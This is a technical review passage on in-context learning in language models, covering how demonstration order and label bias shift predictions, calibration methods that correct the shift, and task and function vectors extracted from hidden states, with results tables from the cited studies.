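### Shifted outputs and lost discrimination

Discrimination is how well the scores separate positive reviews from negative ones, regardless of the threshold. It can be measured by the probability that a randomly chosen positive review scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 100% in every row of the table above. A shift adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change discrimination, and moving the threshold by that amount restores the accuracy.

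An order could instead cause errors that changing the threshold can't fix. Suppose that under some order a quarter of the positive reviews score −1 and a quarter of the negative reviews score +1, while the rest score as before. Half the predictions are still positive and half negative, so they don't look biased toward either label, but accuracy is 75% and no other threshold improves it.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the biases typically result in a simple shift in the model's output probabilities. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 often gave negative reviews more than a 50% probability of being positive. Raising the threshold to 68%, or from 0 to about 0.75 in log-odds, gave 94% accuracy on the validation set. The prompt, including the order of its demonstrations, had therefore barely reduced the model's ability to tell positive reviews from negative ones. This example shows that a shift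 can cause most of a prompt's errors, but a single prompt can't establish how often that happens. Finding the best threshold also required labelled data.

### Contextual calibration

To correct a shift without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues estimate its size by keeping the demonstrations and replacing the query with a content-free input, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each of the two labels a 50% probability for such an input. With "Subpar acting" (negative) and "Beautiful film" (positive) as the demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive.

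Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability the same label received for the content-free input, and picks the label with the larger result:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y}\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{cf}}(y)}$$

In this example, the model might give a review a 55% probability of being positive. Dividing gives 0.55/0.618 ≈ 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45/0.382 ≈ 1.18 for "Negative", so the calibrated answer is "Negative". With two labels, contextual calibration only moves the threshold for answering "Positive", here from 50% to 61.8%. This is equivalent to subtracting ln(0.618/0.382) ≈ 0.48 from the log-odds of "Positive" for every review.

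In the label-pull model, "N/A" contributes no evidence, so its score is exactly the shift. Under PPNN it scores −1.4, a 20% probability of "Positive". Subtracting −1.4 from every score returns positive reviews to +1 and negative ones to −1, which restores 100% accuracy. The same happens for every other order. This gives a test of whether order effects are only a shift. If they are, and "N/A" measures the shift correctly, calibration should make all orders of the same demonstrations equally accurate.

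The choice of content-free input affected accuracy. In a one-shot test on SST-2, Zhao and colleagues measured 66.5% accuracy without calibration, 69.1% when they calibrated with "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." For their main experiments, they averaged the probabilities for "N/A", a mask placeholder and an empty string.

### The variance that calibration leaves

Lu and colleagues found that most prompts with failing orders gave very unbalanced predictions, as a shift would produce. They then applied contextual calibration to two-shot prompts with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Accuracy rose a great deal, so calibration had evidently corrected a real bias, but the variance between orders was still high.

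Zhao and colleagues found similar results for smaller models, but often not for the largest. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation with four demonstrations. In TREC, the model classifies questions by type, and in CB, it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model and dataset | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B, AG News | 44.6 ± 12.2 | 58.0 ± 13.6 |
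| GPT-3 2.7B, AG News | 43.3 ± 8.3 | 71.1 ± 8.5 |
| GPT-3 175B, AG News | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-3 2.7B, TREC | 25.8 ± 11.5 | 38.6 ± 13.2 |
| GPT-3 175B, TREC | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| GPT-3 2.7B, SST-2 | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 79.9 ± 7.8 |
| GPT-3 175B, SST-2 | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| GPT-3 2.7B, CB | 43.5 ± 11.9 | 54.2 ± 4.7 |
| GPT-3 175B, CB | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |

On AG News and TREC, calibration removed most of the spread in the 175-billion-parameter model but none of it in the smaller models, though their average accuracy rose by 13 to 28 points. On CB, however, the spread fell by more than half in both sizes of GPT-3.

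These spreads come from five random sets of demonstrations, each in one arbitrary order and with an uncontrolled mix of labels, so they don't isolate the effect of order. Much of the uncalibrated spread may come from majority-label bias, which varies between sets but not between orders of the same set.

One explanation for the remaining variance is that the content-free input misestimates the shift, and there is good evidence that it can. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that calibrating GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, with "N/A" left it leaning towards "Positive" on sentiment tasks. This would happen if the model treated "N/A" as a mildly negative review. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger error on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question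 and the sentence are "N/A", they match perfectly, so the input is hardly neutral. Contextual calibration lowered the QNLI accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

But such an error doesn't necessarily make accuracy vary between orders. If "N/A" counts as slightly negative by the same amount in every order, all calibrated scores are off by that amount, and in the label-pull model all orders have the same accuracy. Misestimation can explain what Lu and colleagues saw only if the error changes with the order. That's plausible, since the model reads "N/A" in the context of the demonstrations, but neither example above shows it.

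The other explanation is that a bad order makes the model worse at telling the labels apart. The model encodes each demonstration in the context of earlier ones, so a bad order might produce a worse representation of the task, not just a stronger bias towards one label. Calibration couldn't repair this because, with two labels, it only moves the threshold and doesn't change the ranking of the reviews.

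Using labelled data to find the best threshold for each order separately could decide between the two explanations. Any spread that remained, beyond the noise from a finite test set, would be due to lost discrimination. In their closest experiment, Zhao and colleagues searched for the best rescaling of GPT-3 175B's label probabilities on AG News. Contextual calibration came surprisingly close to it, so "N/A" gave a good estimate of the rescaling there. But they compared different sets of demonstrations rather than different orders of the same set.

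### Better estimates of the shift

If the content-free input is the problem, a better estimate of the shift should remove more of the order effect. Two methods from 2023 replaced "N/A" with something closer to real inputs.

Fei and colleagues draw random words from the task's unlabelled texts and join them into strings as long as an average input. They average the model's label probabilities over 20 such strings, then divide its probabilities for each real input by that average, as in contextual calibration. They call this domain-context calibration because it also corrects bias from the subject matter. On a hate-speech task, GPT-J had no preference when given random English words, but gave "hate" a 95% probability when given random words from the dataset. The method improved average macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all labels equally, by 20% for GPT-J over 24 datasets and by 18%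 for GPT-3 on a subset of them.

Most of that gain probably has little to do with order. The improvement was largest on datasets where the vocabulary favoured a label, and reordering the demonstrations doesn't change the vocabulary.

Batch calibration, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the real queries. For a batch of M unlabelled inputs, it averages the model's score for each label and subtracts this average from the score of each input:

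$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\left[p(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}p(y\mid x_j)\right]$$

About ten inputs were enough for a good estimate. The method works best if the labels in the batch are roughly balanced. If nine in ten reviews really are positive, the high average will be accurate, and subtracting it will make some correct answers wrong.

With one demonstration, batch calibration raised average accuracy over 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% in PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% in the larger PaLM 2-L. Zhou and colleagues also permuted one set of demonstrations on RTE, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, and found that order had minimal effect after calibration. This is the best evidence here that a well-estimated shift can account for nearly all of an order effect. But it covers only one dataset, and the models were much stronger than GPT-2, in which Lu and colleagues found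 high variance after calibration.

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends calibration to labels with several tokens. Many earlier implementations use only the first token of each label.

### Choosing orders with balanced predictions

Lu and colleagues tried to pick orders that don't produce lopsided predictions, rather than correcting the predictions made under a bad order.

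First, they use each of the 24 orders as a prompt and have the model continue the text, generating new examples in the same format. They pool these examples into a probing set and discard the generated labels, which may be wrong. Then they have the model classify the whole probing set under each order and score the order by the entropy of the predicted labels. Entropy is highest when the predictions are spread evenly across the labels and zero when they are all the same.

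The score they call GlobalE, for global entropy, uses the share of probing inputs that receive each label. If pₘᵛ is the share labelled v under order m, then

$$\text{GlobalE}_m=-\sum_{v}p_m^v\log p_m^v$$

LocalE, or local entropy, uses the model's confidence in each answer. If pᵢ,ₘᵛ is the probability of label v for probing input i, and D is the probing set, then

$$\text{LocalE}_m=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\sum_{v}p_{i,m}^v\log p_{i,m}^v$$

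GlobalE is low if nearly all inputs receive the same label. LocalE is low if the model is very confident about every input, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that it isn't behaving as it should.

The label-pull model can illustrate both scores with a probing set that is half positive. Under PPNN, every input receives the label "Negative", so GlobalE is 0. Under PNNP, half the inputs receive each label, so GlobalE is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, its maximum for two labels. LocalE is about 0.48 for PPNN and 0.55 for PNNP. Both scores rank PNNP above PPNN, but the difference in LocalE is much smaller.

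On average over eleven datasets, the four orders with the highest GlobalE had an accuracy 13% above that of an average order, and the four with the highest LocalE were 9.6% above. These are relative gains, so 13% on top of an accuracy of 60% would be about 8 points. The benefit varied between models:

| Model and dataset | All orders | Top four by LocalE | Top four by GlobalE | Best four on validation data |
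|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B, SST-2 | 66.8 | 76.7 | 81.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-3 2.7B, SST-2 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, Subj | 59.7 | 69.7 | 70.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-3 175B, Subj | 71.2 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 81.1 |

For GPT-2 1.5B on SST-2, choosing demonstration orders by GlobalE achieved over three quarters of the possible improvement and reduced the standard deviation from 10.8 to 3.9 points. Unbalanced predictions must have caused much of the order effect there. For GPT-3 2.7B on the same dataset, it achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement.

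If order effects were only a shift, the most balanced orders should be close to the best ones on a balanced dataset. The gap for GPT-3 2.7B therefore suggests that some orders make the model worse at telling the classes apart, which entropy can't detect. In the earlier example, GlobalE is at its maximum even though a quarter of the reviews are misclassified. Some of the gap is also due to chance, because the researchers picked the best four orders by their accuracy on 256 validation items. Another possible cause is that the probing set is unbalanced, since it consists of whatever the model generated.

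### Pulls that depend on the demonstration

In the label-pull model, every positive review in fourth place has the same pull. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, argue that the pull also depends on how unexpected the label was. Just before each demonstration's label, the model already has a probability for it, based on the text of that demonstration and all earlier ones. They define surprise as

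$$\text{surprise}_j=-\log p(y_j\mid x_j,\ d_1,\dots,d_{j-1})$$

The surprise is 0.22 if the model gave the actual label a probability of 80%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. On four two-label datasets, Tan and colleagues added one demonstration to a fixed prompt and measured how the model's average lean changed. Among demonstrations with the same label, more surprising ones moved the lean further towards that label.

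This matters for the strict prediction of the label-pull model. Two orders with the pattern PPNN could differ in accuracy because one ends with a surprising review and the other with an obvious one. That difference would still be only a shift, so variation within a label pattern does not prove that order has damaged discrimination.

Surprise calibration passes the sequence of surprises to a small recurrent network, which outputs a correction for each label. Unlike contextual and batch calibration, the method needs labelled training data. Tan and colleagues tested it on eight datasets with three demonstrations, which they chose for each query by word overlap:

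| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Contextual calibration for each query | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| Batch calibration | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Surprise calibration | 78.7% | 81.0% |

Contextual calibration had little effect on average because large gains and losses cancelled out. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 12.8 points on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 7.7 points on a dataset for detecting spam in YouTube comments.

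The size of the surprise seems to contribute only a little to the method's gain. When Tan and colleagues kept only its sign, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on SST-2 and 0.9 on QNLI, but rose by 0.7 on MNLI. Most of the benefit may come from a trained correction that accounts for the labels and their positions. They also tested three rules for ordering the demonstrations by similarity to the query, and their method beat uncalibrated prompting in nearly all cases. They didn't test whether it reduces the spread across all permutations of a set.

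Their experiments also showed the opposite of recency-label bias. Adding a demonstration tended to shift the average prediction away from that demonstration's label. This "anti-recency" effect, measured in detail on sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, faded as the number of demonstrations rose from 3 to 20. In the label-pull model, it would correspond to a negative last weight. Users therefore can't assume that a newer model will lean towards the last label as GPT-3 did.

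### Label bias in newer models

Majority-label bias is still strong in some recent open models. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six base models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, eight demonstrations of a simple task such as labelling "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog". When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B-Base had the largest gap, falling from 86% with balanced labels to 0%.

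With seven "cat" labels out of eight, Qwen3-8B-Base classified 42% of the dogs correctly. Liu treats the fall from 42% to 0% as a near-discontinuity, but accuracy can fall abruptly even when the model's bias toward "cat" grows steadily, because every query close to the threshold flips as soon as the bias passes it.

The models' behavior may be correct by the Bayesian standard, because eight demonstrations with the same label are good evidence for a task in which the answer is always "cat". Liu objects that this can't explain the results with meaningless labels. When the demonstrations had a mix of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". On Liu's account, the models treat the words in the label position as the full list of permitted answers. Standard calibration methods left a gap of 40 points, so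 the usual estimates of a shift are too small to account for the effect.

Liu also looked for evidence that the model still encodes the right answer, using the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's hidden state as if it came from the last layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, this gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat" for nearly all descriptions of dogs at layers 9 to 11, even when every demonstration had the label "cat". By layer 14, the share was 0%. The middle layers may distinguish dogs from cats before later layers shift towards "cat", or they may favour "dog" for every input. The accuracy counts only descriptions of dogs, so it can't separate these explanations, but the same measurement on descriptions of cats would.

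Calibration doesn't always work on practical tasks either. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B decide whether excerpts from computer logs contained an anomaly. Half of the excerpts did, but with two fixed demonstrations, one of the models labeled as few as 1.6% of the excerpts in a dataset anomalous.

They then scored 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt type by label probabilities and counted how many gave fewer than 15% or more than 85% positive answers. The count was 11 without calibration, 10 after contextual calibration and 12 after batch calibration. With two labels, batch calibration sets the threshold at the average probability, so more than 85% of inputs can fall on one side only if a few inputs have extreme scores on the other. If the model had separated normal from anomalous logs well but shifted its scores, the average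 would lie between the two groups. Poor discrimination is therefore a more likely cause than a shift in these cases. The experiment didn't test whether order contributed, because it didn't vary the order of the two demonstrations.

None of the eight combinations with retrieved demonstrations was this unbalanced before calibration. In these, Patel and colleagues gave the model the three labelled excerpts most similar to each query. A pull towards the demonstrations' labels does less harm in this setup, because similar excerpts often have the same label as the query. The pull also changes from query to query, so it doesn't push all predictions towards the same label.

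Demonstrations can also make larger commercial models' predictions more lopsided. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify students by how they prefer to learn. With demonstrations, GPT-4o recognised 112 of 114 students in the more common "sensing" group and none of the 39 in the "intuitive" group. Gemini recognised 108 and 4. Both had already favoured "sensing" without demonstrations. On another pair of groups, demonstrations reversed GPT-4o's preference. These counts don't separate the effect of frequent labels from that of recent ones.

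Balancing the labels in the prompt as a precaution may have side effects. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the related tendency to favour answer options by their place in a list. Using each option letter equally often in the demonstrations could make this bias worse in models with fewer than a trillion parameters. The bias nearly disappeared when models wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Reasoning might also weaken recency-label bias, but the study varied the positions of answer options and other information, not the order of demonstrations.

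## What task vectors and function vectors are

Calibration left much of the spread between prompts in some small models, perhaps because a bad order makes the model represent the task itself less well. Testing that idea requires a way to access the representation, and two groups published one in 2023. Each extracts a vector from few-shot prompts and inserts it into a prompt with no demonstrations, and the model then does the task. One group called its vector a task vector and the other a function vector.

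Both groups worked mostly with word-mapping prompts, in which the model has to turn one word into another:

```
France → Paris
Japan → Tokyo
Chile → Santiago
Egypt →
```

The right continuation is "Cairo". Unlike the film-review prompts, this one has no short list of labels for the model to choose from.

### Extracting a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model handles such a prompt in two stages. The early layers condense the demonstrations into a vector θ, and the later layers apply θ to the query. With S for the demonstrations, x for the query and T for the whole model,

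$$T([S,x])=f(x;\theta),\qquad \theta=\mathcal{A}(S)$$

Here 𝒜 is the stage that produces the vector and f is the stage that applies it. In an ordinary run the stages can mix, because the last arrow can attend to "Egypt" in the early layers and to the demonstrations in the late ones. Hendel and colleagues separated them by using two runs:

1. Replace "Egypt" with an unrelated country, say "Peru", and run the model on the demonstrations followed by "Peru →". This stand-in is called a dummy query.
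2. Store the hidden state of the last arrow after some layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Egypt →" alone. After layer L, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with the stored vector and let the remaining layers finish.

The first run uses a dummy query because, if the query were "Egypt", the stored state might already contain "Cairo", and success in the second run would prove little. The second prompt contains no demonstrations, so they can help only through the vector. Overwriting the arrow's state also erases whatever it had taken from "Egypt" in the first L layers, so the later layers have to retrieve the country again through attention.

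Injection accuracy is the share of correct answers in the second run. Hendel and colleagues chose L by trying different layers on a development set. The best layer was in the middle of the network, at a similar depth in models of different sizes.

They tested seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 tasks with one-token answers. On average, injection kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of the full few-shot prompt, while the models got only 10–20% right with neither vector nor demonstrations. The results for LLaMA 13B, an early Meta model, show how much this varied by task:

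| Task | No demonstrations | Vector injected | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Next letter | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| Last item in a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| English to French | 15% | 70% | 84% |
| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |

In another experiment, Hendel and colleagues left the demonstrations in place and injected a vector for a different task. The demonstrations mapped verbs to the past tense, and the vector came from prompts that mapped verbs to their "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the demonstrations mapped each letter to the next one and the vector was for capitalising, the model capitalised 77% of the time. The vector mostly overrides the demonstrations when the two conflict. This doesn't quite show that the later layers ignore the demonstrations in an ordinary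 run, but it makes this hidden state a good place to look for an order effect.

Task vectors are sometimes readable. Decoded with the logit lens, LLaMA 13B's country-to-capital vector gave "Paris", "capital" and "cities" among its top tokens. Pythia 12B's vector for the same task gave "the", "in" and a string of single letters, although Pythia's vectors also worked.

The name "task vector" has an older meaning, which Hendel and colleagues acknowledge. Ilharco and colleagues had used it for a direction in a model's weights. *When is task vector provably effective for model editing* defines that kind of vector as the weight update from a pre-trained model to a fine-tuned one:

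$$\tau=W_{\text{fine-tuned}}-W_{\text{pre-trained}}$$

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the weight-space task vector τ has up to 8 billion entries, whereas a vector taken from one hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2026) shows that after one epoch of standard gradient descent, τ is exactly the negative gradient of the loss, multiplied by the learning rate. Because τ comes from training and involves no prompt, demonstration order doesn't affect it.

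### Building a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average to GPT-J's hidden state at layer 12 in a prompt without demonstrations. GPT-J then produced antonyms 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they searched for the attention heads that supplied the task information, because only attention heads move information between tokens.

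On the country-to-capital task, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect many prompts that the model answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token over all of them.
2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt, for example to "France → Tokyo, Japan → Santiago, Chile → Paris, Egypt →". The model now has less reason to answer "Cairo".
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of "Cairo" rises. Do this for every head, and average the rises over prompts and tasks.
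4. Take the heads with the largest average rise and add up their outputs from step 1. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add this vector to the last token's hidden state in "Egypt →", about a third of the way through the layers.

For head j in layer ℓ, task t and a set P of prompts for that task, the average output and the function vector are

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}a_{\ell j}(p),\qquad v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in H}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

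where H is the set of selected heads. The score in step 3, called the causal indirect effect, is the difference between two probabilities of the right answer y:

$$\text{CIE}_{\ell j}=P\big(y\mid \tilde p,\ a_{\ell j}:=\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big)-P\big(y\mid\tilde p\big)$$

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt. If patching one head raises the probability of "Cairo" from 5% to 12%, the head's effect on that prompt is 7 percentage points.

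Todd and colleagues used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They used the same heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. At the last token, the selected heads attend mainly to the demonstrations' answers, which in this prompt are "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Santiago".

The researchers built over 40 tasks and concentrated on six, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation. The table gives the average accuracy on those six:

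| Model and intervention | Shuffled demonstrations | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no vector | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, averaged hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no vector | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These percentages include only queries that the model answers correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. Shuffled demonstrations are the easier setting, because they still show the format and the kind of word that should come next.

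The function vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x, GPT-J produced the antonym 1.5% of the time. Adding the antonym vector raised this to 55.2%.

Hendel and colleagues' task vector is the entire hidden state at the arrow, including any information from the dummy query, while a function vector contains only the selected attention heads' output at that position.

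### Later tests of both methods

The function-vector procedure also works on newer models. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, repeated it on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models and extended it to written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, function vectors from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without demonstrations from below 20% to above 50%. These vectors came mostly from different attention heads than the vectors from demonstrations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt had only four in common.

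Function vectors also depend on the format of the prompt. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. This limits the earlier claim that function vectors are robust to context, but it doesn't contradict the experiments behind that claim. Todd and colleagues showed that a vector taken from one format worked in others, which is possible even if those other formats would have produced very different vectors. The distance between two vectors therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much their effects differ.

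Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, found much lower injection accuracies. They inserted vectors at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and averaged accuracy over three word-mapping and four classification datasets. Task vectors reached 37.8% and function vectors 37.3%, while ordinary eight-shot prompts scored just under 80%. Hendel and colleagues had recovered a much larger share of few-shot accuracy, but they searched for the best layer and used no classification datasets of this kind. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

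Yang and colleagues also trained a vector by gradient descent to maximise the probability of the right answers, and it reached 83.5% at the same layer. A single vector can therefore be enough for these tasks even when extraction fails to produce one that is. The trained vector also kept some effect in late layers, where extracted vectors had almost none, which counts against the idea that a model can't use a task vector beyond some critical depth.

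*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han et al., 2025) reports that, in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, how well the hidden states encode the task also predicts accuracy in ordinary few-shot prompting. If a bad demonstration order makes this encoding less distinct, accuracy should fall too, but a correlation across models and tasks doesn't show that order has this effect.

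### The rank-one limit

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an injected task vector acts like one representative demonstration distilled from the originals. They derive this from linear transformers, simplified models whose attention has no exponential. The models learn to infer a matrix W from demonstrations x → y with y = Wx. In the solutions that Dong and colleagues analyse, the arrow's state becomes a weighted sum of the demonstrations, with weights β. The later layers then have a single combined pair to work from, and their estimate of the task is

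$$\hat W=\Big(\sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)^{\top}$$

This matrix has rank one. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, so a rank-one matrix turns every input into a multiple of one fixed vector.

A small example is switching the case of a letter. Write lower-case "a" as (1, 0) and upper-case "A" as (0, 1), and compare two matrices:

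$$W_{\text{up}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{swap}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first has rank one. It turns "a" into "A" but turns "A" into (0, 0), which is neither letter. The second has rank two and turns each letter into the other.

A rank-one matrix can map x to y and y back to x only if the mapping is copying (y = x) or negation (y = −x). All its outputs are multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and must also return x, so c is 1 or −1. Dong and colleagues compare the negation case to antonyms.

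They therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on two-way tasks, such as translating words from English to French and from French to English in the same prompt. In Pythia 12B, injection accuracy was 42% on two-way tasks and between 62% and 85% on the other four groups of tasks.

These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because two-way tasks are also harder with ordinary prompts. Pythia scored 58% on two-way tasks with four demonstrations, and about 16 points lower with injection. On factual tasks such as country-to-capital, it scored 78% with four demonstrations and 63% with injection, a gap of 15 points.

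Individual tasks make a better case. The next table gives results for Llama-7B with ten demonstrations, with the few-shot accuracy first and the injection accuracy second:

| Task | Forward | Backward | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| Present to "-ing" form | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
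| English to French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |

For upper and lower case, the few-shot prompt was perfect in both directions at once, but injection got barely half the answers right. The model usually found the right letter but got the case wrong. Dong and colleagues had predicted the two exceptions, copying and antonyms. With injection, copying scored 98% and antonyms scored 73%, compared with 83% for antonyms with the few-shot prompt.

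The limit is too strict for a language model if taken literally, though. Country-to-capital vectors work well, yet a rank-one mapping couldn't produce the vectors for both "Paris" and "Tokyo", which are surely not multiples of one another. The model's weights presumably store the capitals, and the task vector makes the model look them up.

The dummy query could also explain the failures. If it is a lower-case letter, the last arrow may encode "answer in upper case" when the researchers store its state. The model would then give the right letter in the wrong case when that vector is used with an upper-case query. Copying and antonyms would not have this problem, because their instruction is the same for every query. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a rank-one limit. Extracting separate vectors with lower-case and upper-case dummy queries would help, since each vector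 should work in only one direction if the dummy query is the cause.

The weighted sum suggests how order could affect a task vector, even if the rank-one claim is false. If the weights β were equal, reordering the demonstrations would leave the sum unchanged. Dong and colleagues find that with a causal mask and training that randomly drops tokens, the weights decline from the last demonstration to the first. They report a similar trend in a real language model. With weights that follow this trend, moving "France → Paris" from first place to last would increase its share of the vector.

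Some tasks may need more than one vector even in a single direction. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 3,096 few-shot tasks, each with 30 input-output pairs. Injection again worked best at a middle layer, around the fifteenth, but its success varied widely by type of task. They found that complex tasks relied on several vectors, each specific to a subtask. If the vector for one subtask omits most of what the model has inferred, its sensitivity to demonstration order may differ from the few-shot prompt's.

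### Averaged and per-prompt vectors

To see whether order changes a vector, a researcher has to keep the order effect in it. The vector from a single prompt p can be written as

$$v(p)=\mu_t+\delta(p)$$

where μ is the mean vector for the task and δ is the deviation due to that prompt's demonstrations, their order and its query. Averaging over N independent prompts shrinks the typical size of the deviation by a factor of √N, so with 100 prompts about a tenth is left. If one order gave a vector with 80% injection accuracy and another gave one with 50%, an average over random orders would have a single accuracy and no trace of the difference.

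Order effects can therefore show only in per-prompt vectors, or in averages over prompts that all keep the same order. For a function vector, this takes a small change to the procedure. The researcher can still choose the heads from averages over many prompts, and then add up those heads' outputs on one prompt:

$$v(p)=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in H}a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Todd and colleagues used averaged vectors throughout, and Davidson and colleagues averaged each head's output over 100 prompts. The accuracies they report are therefore not evidence for or against an order effect.

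Hendel and colleagues took each vector from a single prompt, but many later studies did not. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes averaging the arrow's hidden state over many prompts as the typical way to collect a task vector. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), a study of prompts that mix several tasks, built each vector from 100 prompts with 60 demonstrations each. Dong and colleagues, like Hendel and colleagues, used one prompt per vector. The vectors that Yang and colleagues trained do not come from few-shot prompts, so they do not depend on demonstration order.

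A task vector can work without being averaged across prompts. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if injecting it gives accuracy close to few-shot accuracy and higher than accuracy without demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues' per-prompt vectors roughly met that standard on most tasks.

Hendel and colleagues also checked how stable their task vectors were across prompts. For each task, they extracted 50 vectors from LLaMA 7B, each with different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, and the researchers concluded that the choice of demonstrations and dummy query had little influence on the vector.

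That comparison is a weak test because two country-to-capital vectors can be much closer to each other than to any antonym vector and still differ in injection accuracy. The experiment also changed the demonstrations and the dummy query together, so it can't isolate the effect of order. A test of order alone would keep the same demonstration countries and dummy query, extract a vector for each order, and compare the vectors' injection accuracies on the same set of new countries.

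## How the task vector changes as demonstrations accumulate

Hendel and colleagues took each task vector from the end of a complete few-shot prompt. Taking a vector after each demonstration instead shows how the vector develops. This is relevant to order because a model that reads the same demonstrations in two different orders has seen the same pairs by the end, but different pairs at some earlier points.

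### Vectors after 0 to 32 demonstrations

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted task vectors from Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion.

They used 14 simple tasks. Some were word mappings, such as antonyms, capitals and English to French. In others, the model had to pick, count or locate something in a short list of words. None was a text classification task like sorting film reviews. Each demonstration was a line such as "Q: Germany" followed by "A: Berlin", and the prompt ended with "A:" after the query. The last colon therefore has the same role as the last arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts.

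For each task, the researchers used 50 development queries to find the best layer, with eight demonstrations and a dummy query. They then extracted vectors from that layer after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. In a prompt without demonstrations, they replaced the colon's hidden state with each vector and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

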